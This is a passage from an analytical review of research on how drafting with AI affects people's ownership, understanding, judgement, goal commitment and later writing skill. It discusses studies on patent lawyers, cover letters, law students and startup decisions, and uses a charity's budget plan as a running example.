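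Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, found that writers felt less ownership even with much lighter use of AI. Their 176 participants, all with at least an undergraduate degree, each wrote three texts of at least 200 words. They had no AI help with an email proposing a partnership. For a proposal for a new project feature, they could ask the AI for the next sentence and accept or ignore it. For a cover letter, they could get similar suggestions from an AI coach called Emma. The ownership score was the average of four ratings on a seven-point scale, covering whether the text was theirs, whether they felt responsible for it, and how personally and emotionally connected to it they were.

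Ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Writers rated their workload about 0.9 points lower on a similar scale. Judges gave the three kinds of text broadly similar marks, though the proposals did slightly worse. Only about 30% of the words in the assisted texts came from the AI. The writers didn't finish noticeably faster, but they made fewer edits.

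This seems to contradict Yin's finding that collaborating with AI leaves ownership intact. One reason may be that Yin's participants used the AI to develop ideas they already had, while a tool that supplies the next sentence gives writers words they didn't come up with. Some of the drop could also come from the kind of document, because Zhang's participants wrote the email without AI and the cover letter with it. People may feel differently about an email than about a letter applying for a job at a made-up company. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the document from the effect of AI.

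Their comparison of writing styles doesn't have this problem, because they assigned the styles at random. Half of the participants gave the researchers a sample of their earlier writing, and the AI imitated its tone and sentence structure. These participants felt 0.43 points more ownership of their assisted texts than the others did, which makes up for nearly half of the loss. They felt this even though they took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI.

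That is a good reason not to use ownership as a measure of understanding. A software company could raise its users' ownership scores by teaching the model to sound like them, and they would know no more about their plans. *The convergence paradox* describes a related result from earlier experiments, the "ghostwriter effect", in which people formally claimed authorship of AI-written text without feeling that it was theirs. The director could therefore sign the plan, feel that it was hers or understand it without doing the other two.

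People's feelings about work also depend on whether they believe AI did it. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which participants saw identical slogans, and those who thought AI had made them judged them more harshly. The label also made the task seem slightly less meaningful and noticeably reduced the effort participants wanted to put into it, even though they hadn't worked with an AI. *Beyond Performance*, a conference poster by Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026), reports that among 408 participants, completing a task with AI reduced meaning and ownership, but less so for people who were satisfied with their jobs. That suggests some of the effect reflects how people already feel about their work.

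People mostly explain ownership in terms of control. In August 2026, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one recent task they had done with AI that felt like theirs, and one that didn't. The 52 complete answers came mainly from highly educated people who use AI heavily, so the percentages don't generalise. One respondent said of a task that didn't feel like theirs, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge". Others kept their sense of ownership by leading the work, or by rewriting or rejecting what the AI gave them. Some found bad drafts useful because disagreeing with them showed them what they wanted, which is a small point in favour of starting from an AI draft.

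The same survey shows that people can feel that work is theirs even when they couldn't have made it without AI. Asked about the task that felt like theirs, only 42% of respondents said they could definitely have done it without AI, compared with 63% for the task that didn't. The projects that felt like theirs included illustrations for children's books and graphic novels by people who couldn't draw. Those that didn't were more often chores, such as routine emails, that people were glad to hand over. A department head who sees her annual plan as a chore may feel it isn't hers, however well she understands it.

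### Whether they understand it

Direct evidence on comprehension is much thinner. It comes mainly from the programming experiment by Oertel and colleagues, in which people missed more of the planted errors in code they had produced with an assistant than in code they had written themselves. Finding an error takes some grasp of how the code works, so this task comes closer to testing understanding than quoting a sentence does. The result supports claim 2, but the loss was moderate.

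It is hard to say whether the loss would be larger or smaller for a plan. A programmer who pasted some code can work out what it does by reading it, because the code contains everything that makes it run. The director can learn what her plan proposes by reading it, and she may even find reasons in it for the 15% cut. But those reasons did not lead anyone at the charity to choose the cut, and the plan may not mention options that a person writing it would have considered and dropped. If comprehension includes knowing why the alternatives were rejected, someone who only reads the plan can't fully comprehend it.

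Some people report that they don't fully understand what AI drafted for them. A respondent to Wei and colleagues said they didn't understand much of the code AI had written for them, didn't consider it their work, and would probably be annoyed if they had to fix it later. In *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration*, students who handed their work to AI said they knew its content less well, while those who set the goals, judged the output and revised it in their own voice said they could explain the result. These reports of poor understanding come from people who had noticed the problem. Writers who overrate their memory, as Zindulka's participants did, may also overrate their understanding, and a survey would miss them.

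The studies differ a great deal in whom they tested, and on what:

| Study | People | What they produced | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmyna and colleagues | 54, mostly students | Essays on exam questions | Recall, ownership, brain activity |
| Zindulka and colleagues | 184 adults online | Short ideas and sentences | Recognition, source memory |
| Yin's experiment, in Tkacik | About 270 professionals | Writing tasks like those in their jobs | Ownership, meaning, confidence, satisfaction |
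| Zhang and colleagues | 176 graduates online | Email, proposal, cover letter | Ownership, workload, quality of the text |
| Wei and colleagues | 52 heavy users of AI, mainly | Their own everyday tasks | Ownership, as people remembered it |
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, academics and developers | Code | Comprehension, by finding errors |

Only Yin and her colleagues matched writing tasks to the participants' occupations. Zhang and colleagues used documents that people write at work, but they recruited graduates in general, who may never have had to write a proposal. Both teams measured how people felt about the text, not what they understood of it. The researchers who tested comprehension used code. None of these researchers tested workers' understanding of plans they had drafted with AI for their own jobs.

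Such a quiz would be harder to mark than a search for planted errors, because a strategy has no answer key. But a colleague who knows the organisation could judge whether the author can explain why she rejected the obvious alternatives and what she would change if the budget fell again. Managers who expect such questions may prepare for them, as the MIT essayists evidently did after the first session, but the essayists only needed to have one sentence ready. To answer the chair's question about the £20,000, the director would have to do the thinking she skipped by using the draft before the meeting began.

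## Judgement and goals in AI-assisted planning

The director can still check the model's plan before she meets her trustees. Claim 3 is that checking won't replace the thinking she skipped, and claim 4 is that the charity will make worse decisions as a result. Most of the evidence on claim 3 comes from surveys in which workers report how hard they think when they use AI. To test claim 4, researchers have to compare people's decisions or follow what they do next, and only a few have tried.

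### What workers report about their own thinking

Westerfield took her point about planners from a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025), which asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) summarises the finding that workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) notes that the workers also described the shift towards checking and overseeing that Westerfield discusses.

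These workers rated their own effort, which is an imperfect guide to how well they thought, and they may trust AI most with tasks that need little thought. Workers couldn't report serious mistakes they had let through without noticing. The survey also counts verification as critical thinking, so a worker could truthfully report a lot of critical thinking without ever questioning the goal.

Michael Gerlich studied 666 people for a paper that the journal *Societies* published and later corrected. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* that those who used AI tools often showed weaker critical thinking, largely because they offloaded more, and that the link was strongest among younger people. But Gerlich studied everyone at a single point in time, so the data can't show which came first, and people who find reasoning difficult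 may turn to AI more often. Another reason for doubt is a theoretical review, described by Dolan (2026) in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, which argues that offloading can erode particular learned skills but that basic cognitive abilities are probably more resilient. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) also sets Gerlich's result beside an experiment by Suriano and colleagues, in which structured conversations with ChatGPT promoted students' critical thinking.

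The largest of these surveys, Baldeo (2026), covers 1,923 working adults and appeared in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*, a journal of the American Psychological Association. Its title refers to "executive function attenuation", a weakening of the abilities people use to plan and control what they do. AfroTech's *Study finds more reliance on GenAI is linked to lower confidence* reports that Baldeo recruited through LinkedIn, online forums, professional networks and direct invitations to reach people who already used AI in their everyday work. People who relied on it more were less confident. Again, less confident people may rely on AI more, and a sample of regular users allows little comparison with people who don't use it. Baldeo runs ID Quotient Advisory Group, which issued the press release, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

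*Family-school autonomy support for children's responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* summarises a survey of 589 students and early-career workers that improves on these designs by questioning people three times. The survey separated "dependent" offloading, in which people hand the core thinking to AI, from "autonomous" offloading, in which they use AI for support and keep control of the reasoning. Dependent offloaders reported lower motivation and worse cognitive outcomes, and autonomous offloaders reported the opposite, but the immediate benefits were the same for both. If so, a manager can't tell which kind of user she is from how much the AI seems to help her. The outcomes are self-reported, though, and the survey can't rule out that less motivated people choose to hand more of their thinking to AI.

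### Catching a wrong answer

Experiments can show whether people notice when AI is wrong. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues circulated the results of an influential experiment with management consultants. AI helped the consultants with tasks it could do. On a task the researchers chose because it was beyond the model, consultants who used AI were more likely to produce a wrong solution than those who worked alone. The researchers called the uneven boundary between these kinds of task a "jagged frontier".

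This is better evidence for claim 3 than any of the surveys. The consultants were capable of solving the problem, since those without AI got it right more often. If checking an answer were as good as working one out, the consultants with AI would have caught the mistake. The model is several generations old and current models solve much harder problems, so the experiment is outdated as a measure of what AI gets wrong. Its findings about people may be less outdated. If Bainbridge is right that people are bad at watching for rare events, they could get worse at catching errors as models make fewer of them.

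Later work mostly agrees. Kewenig and colleagues review several studies in which people adopted AI output with little scrutiny and became more confident in themselves as they did so. They cite Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), who report that AI advice makes people less willing to answer "I don't know", even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. Su and colleagues cite a similar finding that searching with a language model made people faster but prone to relying on incorrect answers.

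Su's team also directly tested how people check AI-written text. Their 398 participants wrote an essay on the four-day working week from summaries of four sources, then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources without AI help. Half of the passages were sound, and the rest either misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support. While writing the essay, some participants could get text from a chatbot from the start, but others first had to state a position and an argument for it. The second group spent longer on the essay and checked the passages faster, so the total time hardly differed.

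A third group had the same delay but did not have to state a position. The people who had stated one found errors faster than this group and about as accurately. So forming a view first seems to make checking more efficient, which suggests that checking draws on earlier thinking instead of replacing it. But the gain was mainly in speed, and anyone could find the errors in the passages by going back to the sources, whereas the director has no source she could check to learn that cutting every programme by 15% is a mistake.

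### Who shapes the goal in a conversation

A study of real conversations partly supports the defence that people who use AI still set the goals themselves. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) analysed 638 logs of people working with chatbots: 293 on writing, 177 on programming, 92 on data analysis and 76 on planning. They estimated that models make 11% to 26% of the contributions that shape a goal.

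The researchers treated a goal as a desired outcome plus the requirements it has to meet. For "a full-day itinerary in Manhattan", one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch. A language model listed the requirements in each conversation and traced who had introduced or changed each one. It also recorded indirect influence, such as when a question from the chatbot led the user to state a new requirement. The researchers checked a random sample by hand and found the analysis more than 90% accurate.

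People did most of the goal-shaping in every kind of task, while the chatbots did 96% to 99% of the execution. The chatbots rarely influenced the overall goal, but they influenced sub-goals more and individual requirements most. They took a larger part in programming and data analysis than in writing and planning.

This is less reassuring for planners than it first appears. Priorities in a plan are often set in the details, so a small share of the goal-shaping can include the decisions that matter most. In the charity's plan, the director set the overall goal by asking for £60,000 of savings that would protect the mission, and the model added the requirement that every programme lose the same share. This scoring would give the director most of the credit for shaping the goal, even though the only choice the trustees need to argue about came from the model.

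Her vague request also makes the model likely to contribute more than average. Kim and colleagues ran simulations in which one model played the user and another the assistant. The assistant introduced 31% of the requirements in the basic version, and 70% when the simulated user gave only broad hints.

Real conversations might contain many such cases, but the logs probably miss the worst of them. The researchers selected tasks that involve sustained collaboration and filtered out conversations that didn't look collaborative, so a manager who types one request and accepts the result is unlikely to be in the data. AI agents introduced fewer requirements than chatbots did, with a share of 18% in planning tasks against 38% for chatbots. But agents may have made just as many choices, because the method counts only requirements that appear in the conversation and misses options an agent picks silently.

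The study also found that when the chatbot had influenced a requirement that the user then stated, the influence came from something the chatbot had produced, such as a draft or a plan, in 60% of the sampled cases. Seeing a draft can evidently help people work out what they want, as some of Wei and colleagues' respondents said.

Kewenig's team cites the study as evidence that users overestimate their own contributions, but it supports this only for execution, not for goals. Ten people planned a trip with a chatbot, rated who had contributed what on a five-point scale, and rated it again after seeing a tool's analysis of their conversation. On average, they lowered their rating of their own part in the execution by 1.8 points and raised their rating of their part in shaping the goals by 0.2. Nine of the ten noticed something about the collaboration that they had missed. One accepted the final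 result but added, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". With only ten participants, some of whom may have shifted their ratings towards whatever numbers the tool showed them, the study is limited evidence for any general claim about how well people know their own contributions.

In the simulations, the number of requirements people and models created had almost no correlation with the quality of the finished work (−0.002). This makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether anyone thought about the goal.

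### Choosing between two startups

The best direct test of claim 4 is *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, an experiment published in *Strategy Science*. It measures decision-makers' mental representations (the simplified pictures of a problem that they work from) and whether they make the right prediction.

The researchers recruited people online who had held a job with responsibility for business strategy, and included 348 of them in the analysis. Their average age was 42, and about 70% described themselves as managers or top-level employees. Each person watched pitch videos for two products on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, listed the pros and cons of each startup as an investor would see them, weighted each item from 0 to 7, and said which startup would do better. The researchers already knew that Vitaloop, which made a water-filter bottle, had raised its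 money, delivered on time and gone on sale elsewhere, while Tidee, which sold a charging and storage device for power sockets, had failed on all three.

The researchers randomly gave some participants a chatbot based on GPT-4o and left the others to work alone. They also gave some three minutes per startup, including the video, and the others as long as they liked. They scored each person's lists in three ways:

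- Breadth is the number of categories the items fall into, out of ten per startup, such as market size, costs, funding and value to the customer.
- Depth is the average number of items per category.
- Consensus is how closely a person's lists match the average participant's. The scores are negative, and a score nearer zero means a closer match.

| | No time limit, no AI | No time limit, AI | Time limit, no AI | Time limit, AI |
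|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87 | 85 | 105 | 71 |
| Breadth | 4.1 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Depth | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Consensus | −1.0 | −2.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Chose the successful startup | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |
| Felt ownership | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Information overload | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

With no time limit, people who had the chatbot considered more than twice as many categories as those without it, in less detail, and their lists were less like everybody else's. Topics beyond the customer, such as costs and industry structure, made up 42% of their items, against 17% without AI. The differences in how often people chose the right startup were not statistically significant, although if mental representations drive decisions, people with the chatbot should have chosen much better or much worse than the others.

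One reason may be that the lists didn't show what people had in mind. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to answer requests for pros and cons with ten of each, one for each category they later used to score breadth. Anyone who copied its answer got a near-perfect breadth score without widening their view of the startup. The researchers warn of "copy-and-paste representations". The consensus score also correlated strongly with breadth (−0.80), so a long list scored as unusual largely because it was long.

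Another reason is that breadth was barely related to choosing correctly (the correlation was 0.07), although earlier experiments had linked people's representations to their foresight. A longer list of considerations doesn't show how much each one matters. The director could ask a model for ten arguments for and against cutting the mentoring scheme, but she would still have to decide whether the loss to 20 teenagers outweighs the rest. The chatbot was also restricted to information from the pitch videos, which everyone had watched, so it could add nothing new about the market.

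"No effect" may also be too strong a reading. The researchers designed the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, and each person made only one choice between the same two startups. With groups this small, the results under the time limit are compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 percentage points from using AI to a gain of about 25. In a repeat of the test with a different pair, a milk frother that succeeded and an electric wagon that didn't, AI users under the time limit chose significantly better. In the main test, the researchers excluded 37% of the AI users under the time limit, against fewer than 8% of people in the other groups, for reasons such as not using the chatbot or failing to complete the task. Including everyone reduced these AI users' advantage from 11 percentage points to 7.

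The experiment doesn't support the claim that AI makes people's decisions worse, and gives some hint that it may help people in a hurry. But people who used AI felt about half a standard deviation less ownership of the lists and the decision, and about 0.6 standard deviations more information overload. They felt more rushed even when they had no time limit. They also remembered fewer of the pros and cons they had thought of themselves, and remembered the chatbot's even less well.

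These side effects could not do harm in the experiment because it ended when people made their choice. An investor who picks a startup and moves on may not need to remember why. The charity director does, because she has to defend the cut, carry it out and adapt it when the charity loses another £20,000. The experiment tests only the decision, while Claim 4 also covers the later action.

### Plans that impressed investors

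A plan can also look good when nobody has thought it through. Felipe Csaszar, Harsh Ketkar and Hyunjin Kim showed this using business plans from a European accelerator, a programme that selects and supports startups. According to Texas McCombs' *Need a Business Plan?*, they took five plans the accelerator had accepted and five it had rejected, gave GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's own description of the problem, and had it write the rest.

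They then showed a mix of the plans to 250 evaluators, who averaged five years of investing experience and seven of management experience. Each evaluator judged ten plans and never saw both versions of the same one. The evaluators rated the machine-written plans higher on every criterion, including innovation, viability and writing quality. They were also 5 percentage points more likely to accept the startups with these plans into the accelerator, and 3 points more likely to invest or ask to meet the founder.

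GPT-3.5 is very weak by current standards, so a model today would probably win by more. That helps a founder applying to an accelerator, because the document gets her the interview.

But no founder had seen these plans, so none understood them. The model supplied the customers, the prices and the route to market, and the evaluators scored the text. A founder who submitted the machine's version would have had a better chance of acceptance, even though she had thought only about the problem she started with. The experiment therefore shows, as the Groningen one suggested, that evaluators can't infer understanding from a good plan. Investors used to learn something from a founder's ability to write a coherent plan, and now they have to learn it by asking her questions.

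In a second experiment, the researchers had GPT score 138 plans from ten rounds of a startup competition. Three to five investors and other experts had scored each plan. GPT's scores matched the judges' average more closely than the judges' scores matched one another. This comparison somewhat favors GPT, because an average of several judges is steadier than any one of them, so almost any sensible score will match the average better than it matches a single judge. Even so, a founder could use a model both to write her plan and to check it.

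That changes claim 3, because the person who checks the plan need not be the one who would have to learn from it. Investors broadly agree on what makes a good business plan, and a model can learn their standards. The charity has no equivalent standard. A model could rate the 15% cut highly for clarity and feasibility, but somebody would still have to specify whether the charity exists to help the most people or to go where nobody else will.

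### Goals that a model wrote

People may be less willing to act on goals they didn't form themselves. To test this, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, recruited 470 American adults in early 2026 who hadn't made any New Year's resolutions. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year, answering questions such as what its most significant moments had been. The researchers then randomly assigned half to write three personal goals of 30 to 50 words each. The other half received three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and had to retype them word for word so that both groups did some typing.

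The researchers rated whether each goal was specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, a checklist known as SMART that managers often use. Two weeks later, 332 people returned to say what they remembered and whether they had taken at least one concrete step towards each goal.

| | Wrote their own goals | Got the model's goals |
|---|---|---|
| SMART quality, 1 to 5 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Ownership, 1 to 7 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
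| Commitment, 1 to 7 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| "Reflects what I truly want", 1 to 7 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Felt capable of achieving them, 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Goals acted on within two weeks, of 3 | 1.95 | 1.43 |
| Acted on at least two goals | 73% | 47% |

The model's goals were far better by the usual standard, but people acted on them less. The effects on attitudes were very large. People's sense of ownership fell by 1.38 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 in an earlier study of AI-assisted text. People who wrote their own goals also remembered them more accurately, although the model's goals contained more numbers and deadlines that could have aided recall. These results are the strongest evidence so far for the second half of claim 4, that later action suffers.

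Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to authorship because both groups first wrote the same kind of reflection. But the groups' goals also differed in content. The reflection questions didn't mention goals, so the model had to guess what each person wanted from an account of the previous year, and the ratings suggest that it often guessed wrong. Someone who would rather learn Spanish has a good reason not to train for a 10-kilometre race, whoever wrote the goal. To isolate the effect of authorship, the researchers would have needed a third group that chose its own goals and had the model word them. Fourie's defence of delegating only the wording depends on how such a group would do.

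The measure of action may also favour people who wrote their own goals. Someone whose goal is to "be healthier" can count eating one salad as a concrete step, but someone whose goal is to swim twice a week for eight weeks can only count swimming. Participants also reported their own actions and knew that a model had written the goals.

The feeling of ownership explained only about a third of the gap in action, and that estimate is imprecise enough that the true share could be close to zero. The simplest possible explanations for the rest are that people remembered the model's goals less well and wanted them less. The lack of reasons for the goals may also have mattered. In the 1988 experiments on assigned goals, people committed to a goal much more readily when somebody gave them reasons for it, whereas Chi's participants received three finished goals to copy out, without any argument for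 them.

People with little general confidence in their own abilities lost the most ownership, about 55% more than confident people did. Chi and colleagues say, based on earlier research, that these people are also the most likely to ask an AI for help with their goals, but they did not test this.

Other researchers have tested tools that leave the writing to the person. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots that guided people through writing their own goals, made suggestions and gave feedback. According to Chi's review, people wrote better goals with this help but were no more committed to them or determined to act. Users of an AI coach for career goals had made more progress after two weeks than people who got no support, but people who answered a written questionnaire covering the same ground did just as well. The questions seem to have helped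 more than the AI did, which fits the experience of Shell's consultants.

None of these experiments used goals for a team or an organisation. People drop personal resolutions because nobody else is watching, but a manager often acts on a goal because her boss or trustees will ask about it. She would probably follow through on more of a machine-written plan than Chi's participants did. Whether that is good depends on the plan. With the even 15% cut, the charity might do better if its director were slow to act, as many of the people given a model's goals were.

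## Writing skill once the AI is taken away

The people who copied out a model's goals used AI once. Drafting with it every week may also change someone as a writer, for the worse according to the deskilling argument. Several teams have tested this by letting people write legal documents, cover letters or essays with AI, then taking it away and comparing their work with that of people who never had it. People who had used AI mostly did at least as well without it as people who hadn't, which is surprising given the losses that other researchers found in mathematics, coding and medicine.

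### The apprenticeship argument

The worry about writing is most developed in law, where new recruits learn much of the job by drafting for someone more senior. In *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, Cline, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, describes how a junior associate writes a memo, a senior lawyer marks it up heavily, and the associate revises it. Cline argues that an associate who has written forty motions to dismiss a case has learned things she couldn't learn from reading forty excellent ones. Writing makes her organise what she knows, notice the gaps and commit herself before she is sure.

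If a model writes the memo, the associate starts as a reviewer without the experience that reviewing requires. Experienced lawyers notice a missing precedent largely because they once missed one themselves and were corrected. Cline thinks research tools take away practice too. Juniors learn how cases relate by following citations from one to the next, and they don't learn this when a tool returns the three most relevant cases. Expecting to win and then losing also teaches them to judge how strong an argument is, whereas a confident, well-formatted analysis hides the uncertainty.

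Cline warns that firms may not notice the problem, because AI improves the weakest lawyers' work most. She concludes that a competent AI draft is "worse than no draft at all" for learning.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) suggests why a sensible junior would keep relying on an AI tool. When the tool's advice is usually right, accepting it is a good choice each time, but by always accepting it she misses the practice that would have made her an expert.

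Cline reports no experiment of her own, but researchers can test her argument. If she is right, juniors' work should improve most while they have the AI, and those who have used it should then be worse at reviewing a draft alone than those who haven't.

### Patent lawyers after three months

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms that bears on both predictions. A patent application describes an invention and defines the protection the inventor wants, so a stray "must" or "essential" can narrow that protection. David Autor is an economist at MIT, and his six co-authors work for Google. The firms draft patents for Google, which also ran and paid for the study, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*.

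The researchers randomly gave 90 of the lawyers a Google writing tool for three months, while the other 43 kept using their usual software. According to Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed summary in Korean, the tool rewrote passages on request, inserted new ones, commented on the text as an editor or expert might, and looked for inconsistencies. It was therefore more of an editing tool than one for producing whole first drafts.

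After about 10 days, and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of an application from an inventor's notes made up by the researchers. Two lawyers from an outside firm marked each draft without knowing who had used AI. Drafts from the AI group scored 0.34 standard deviations higher at 10 days and 0.38 higher at 90. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than senior lawyers, as Cline would expect.

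Then everyone worked without AI. The lawyers received an AI-written application full of errors of substance and style, and had to correct it and list its strengths and weaknesses. Seniors who had used the tool for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who hadn't. Juniors who had used it scored about the same on average as other juniors, but had more strong scores and more low ones, according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only people who already understood the work had improved their skills.

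The contrast between juniors and seniors is uncertain. Only 24 juniors did the unaided task, and just seven of them were in the group without AI. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the margin of error on the juniors' result at about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so they may have gained as much as the seniors or lost a good deal. The same calculation gives a margin of about 0.5 for the seniors' gain of 0.45 standard deviations.

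Only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished, though a similar share dropped out of each group (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). The researchers' original plan, which would have produced firmer results, was for up to 350 lawyers to correct sample drafts in both rounds (Autor, 2025, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*). According to Park, the lawyers did the unaided correction only at the end, so no earlier score shows whether some of the AI users were better reviewers to begin with.

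The unaided task also tested reviewing, on a machine-written text. A senior who had spent three months correcting a model's prose had practised almost exactly that. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke a job into parts, steered the AI and examined its output critically, while novices more often pasted, delegated and skimmed. If the patent lawyers behaved the same way, the seniors got much more practice at reviewing than the juniors did. Nobody had to write an application without AI at the end, so the experiment can't show whether either group became better or worse at drafting.

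Cline's prediction about assisted work therefore held up, but her prediction about reviewing did not, because on average the juniors who used AI did no worse than those who didn't. Some may still have fallen behind while others pulled ahead, and three months is a short part of a training that lasts years.

### Learning from a good example

Experiments on cover letters count against the claim that a competent AI draft is worse than none. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,238 people online, most of them with degrees. Everyone edited a bad cover letter and then took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "Less is more". They were then randomly assigned to rewrite another letter with an AI tool that applied the principles instantly, rewrite it unaided, or skip the practice. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter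 without AI.

People who practised with the tool typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, but they then wrote better letters, by 0.38 standard deviations. When most of the participants came back a day later, the gap was 0.41. A separate group compared pairs of letters and chose the one that would make them more likely to offer an interview. They chose letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from people who had practised alone 50% of the time.

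Lira and colleagues suspected that people learned by seeing a good letter. They tested this in another experiment with 2,003 people, in which one group only read a letter that the AI had rewritten and couldn't edit it. This group later did 0.37 standard deviations better than people who had practised alone. People who used the tool did about as well, at 0.34 better, so seeing one good example seems to account for the whole benefit of using the tool.

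In another experiment, 2,997 participants drafted a letter, then improved it with an AI tool, with Google searches, or with comments and a rewritten version from a professional editor. The 49 editors had an average of 25 years' experience. When tested without help, people who had used the AI scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than people who had worked with an editor's feedback, although judges thought the two groups' letters were equally likely to win an interview.

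These results count against Cline, but the AI group was compared with people who had little practice. Those who rewrote a letter alone spent about four minutes on it, and the next day they did no better than people who hadn't practised at all. A single round of editing is a poor substitute for the corrections an associate gets on many drafts, each building on the last. The scoring also somewhat favoured the AI group, because the researchers had GPT-4o rate each letter on the five principles from the lesson, the same ones the AI tool applied. The judges who compared the letters found a smaller difference.

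People may have learned mainly what a well-presented letter looks like. Lira and colleagues point out that a single letter shows the principles at a glance, whereas the answer to a mathematics or programming problem often doesn't reveal how anyone reached it. A plan shows some of its principles on the page, but not all of the reasoning behind it. The charity director could learn from the model's two-page plan to open with the decision and put a cost beside each option, but not how to choose between her two promises to donors, because the plan avoids that choice.

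### Better notes or better reasoning

Legal analysis requires more than presentation. Four law professors at the University of Minnesota ran an experiment with about 100 students, all past their first year. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes the tasks. Each student played an associate whose boss wanted a memo explaining an unfamiliar legal rule, based only on five sources. One randomly chosen group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others worked without AI. The students then answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources. Finally, they wrote a second memo without AI, applying the rule to a client's case and answering the other side's arguments.

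In Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, students who used AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better, and they finished sooner. Once they lost the AI, they showed no loss of comprehension and wrote better second memos than the other students, though the professors had predicted they would do worse.

Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, discussed the result with readers in Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?*. He thinks the AI helped students understand the sources, and that this understanding carried over. A simpler possible explanation is that students could consult their own first memo while writing the second, which gave the AI group much better notes. Good notes help a lawyer with a client, but they don't show that she has become better at analysis. To test that, the experiment would have had to give students a new rule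 to work out alone, but both memos concerned the same rule.

One reader objected that the students without AI were short of time. Schwarcz replied that the sources came to less than 5,000 words, that the team had tested the 75-minute limit beforehand, and that these students took 69 minutes on average. He acknowledged that the team couldn't tell how much of that time they spent reading. If the students had to rush the reading to leave time for writing, part of the AI group's advantage might disappear with a longer limit.

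Another reader distinguished between applying a framework that someone else has specified and building one to suit the situation. The students applied one, since the boss's email told them what to work out and from which sources. The charity director has to build her own, because no packet of sources contains her goals.

At the end, all the students had 20 minutes to revise their second memo with Gemini. Many of the weaker memos improved, while some of the strongest got slightly worse. The professors suspect that the AI was replacing careful thought, and they advise lawyers not to use it when they are tired or artificially short of time. The pattern is suggestive, but some of it would appear even if the AI made no difference, because the highest-scoring memos probably included a few that were marked generously and would tend to score lower if marked again. Every student used AI for the revision,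 so the professors had no comparison group to separate the AI's effect from this variation in marking.

### Essays and customer chats

Two experiments on students who wrote essays with AI seem to contradict each other. The undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's experiment learned more with AI than without it, and were still ahead a week later. Fan and colleagues' experiment with 117 university students, which Riva and colleagues review, found that ChatGPT improved their essays but produced no clear gain in what they knew or could apply elsewhere, compared with students who had other kinds of support. Fan and colleagues called this "metacognitive laziness", meaning that students rely on the tool to monitor their thinking for them.

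How the students spent their time may explain some of the difference. Contractor and Reyes's students who had AI worked for as long as the others, but spent 10% less time drafting and more time reading and searching. They appear to have used the AI to get through the writing and then studied the topic. Those who asked it for explanations retained more than those who had it write, but they chose that approach themselves and may have been more motivated. Students who had used AI were also more likely to break the rules in the unaided test, so there is reason for some caution about the gain, even though the researchers supervised the test.

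The two results may not conflict. Fan's 117 students were divided among at least three groups, so each had about 40 people at most. An experiment of that size would usually miss a gain of 0.27 standard deviations, which is what Contractor and Reyes found.

Customer-support agents write for a living too, although their texts are short replies to people with software problems. Their employer introduced an assistant trained on millions of earlier conversations, including those of its best agents, which suggested questions to ask and ways to explain an answer. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, reports that productivity rose by around 30% among the less experienced and less skilled agents, twice the average gain. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience performed like agents with six months' experience who didn't have it. The most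 skilled agents became only a little faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

Agents kept some of these gains during real outages in their paid work, not in a test. The result also fits the cover-letter experiments, because the assistant had spent months showing novices examples of what the best agents would say. But the main measure was how many problems an agent solved per hour. A novice who has learned good answers to common problems will solve more of them during an outage, and may still not know what to do when a customer has an unfamiliar one.

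### Why the results differ

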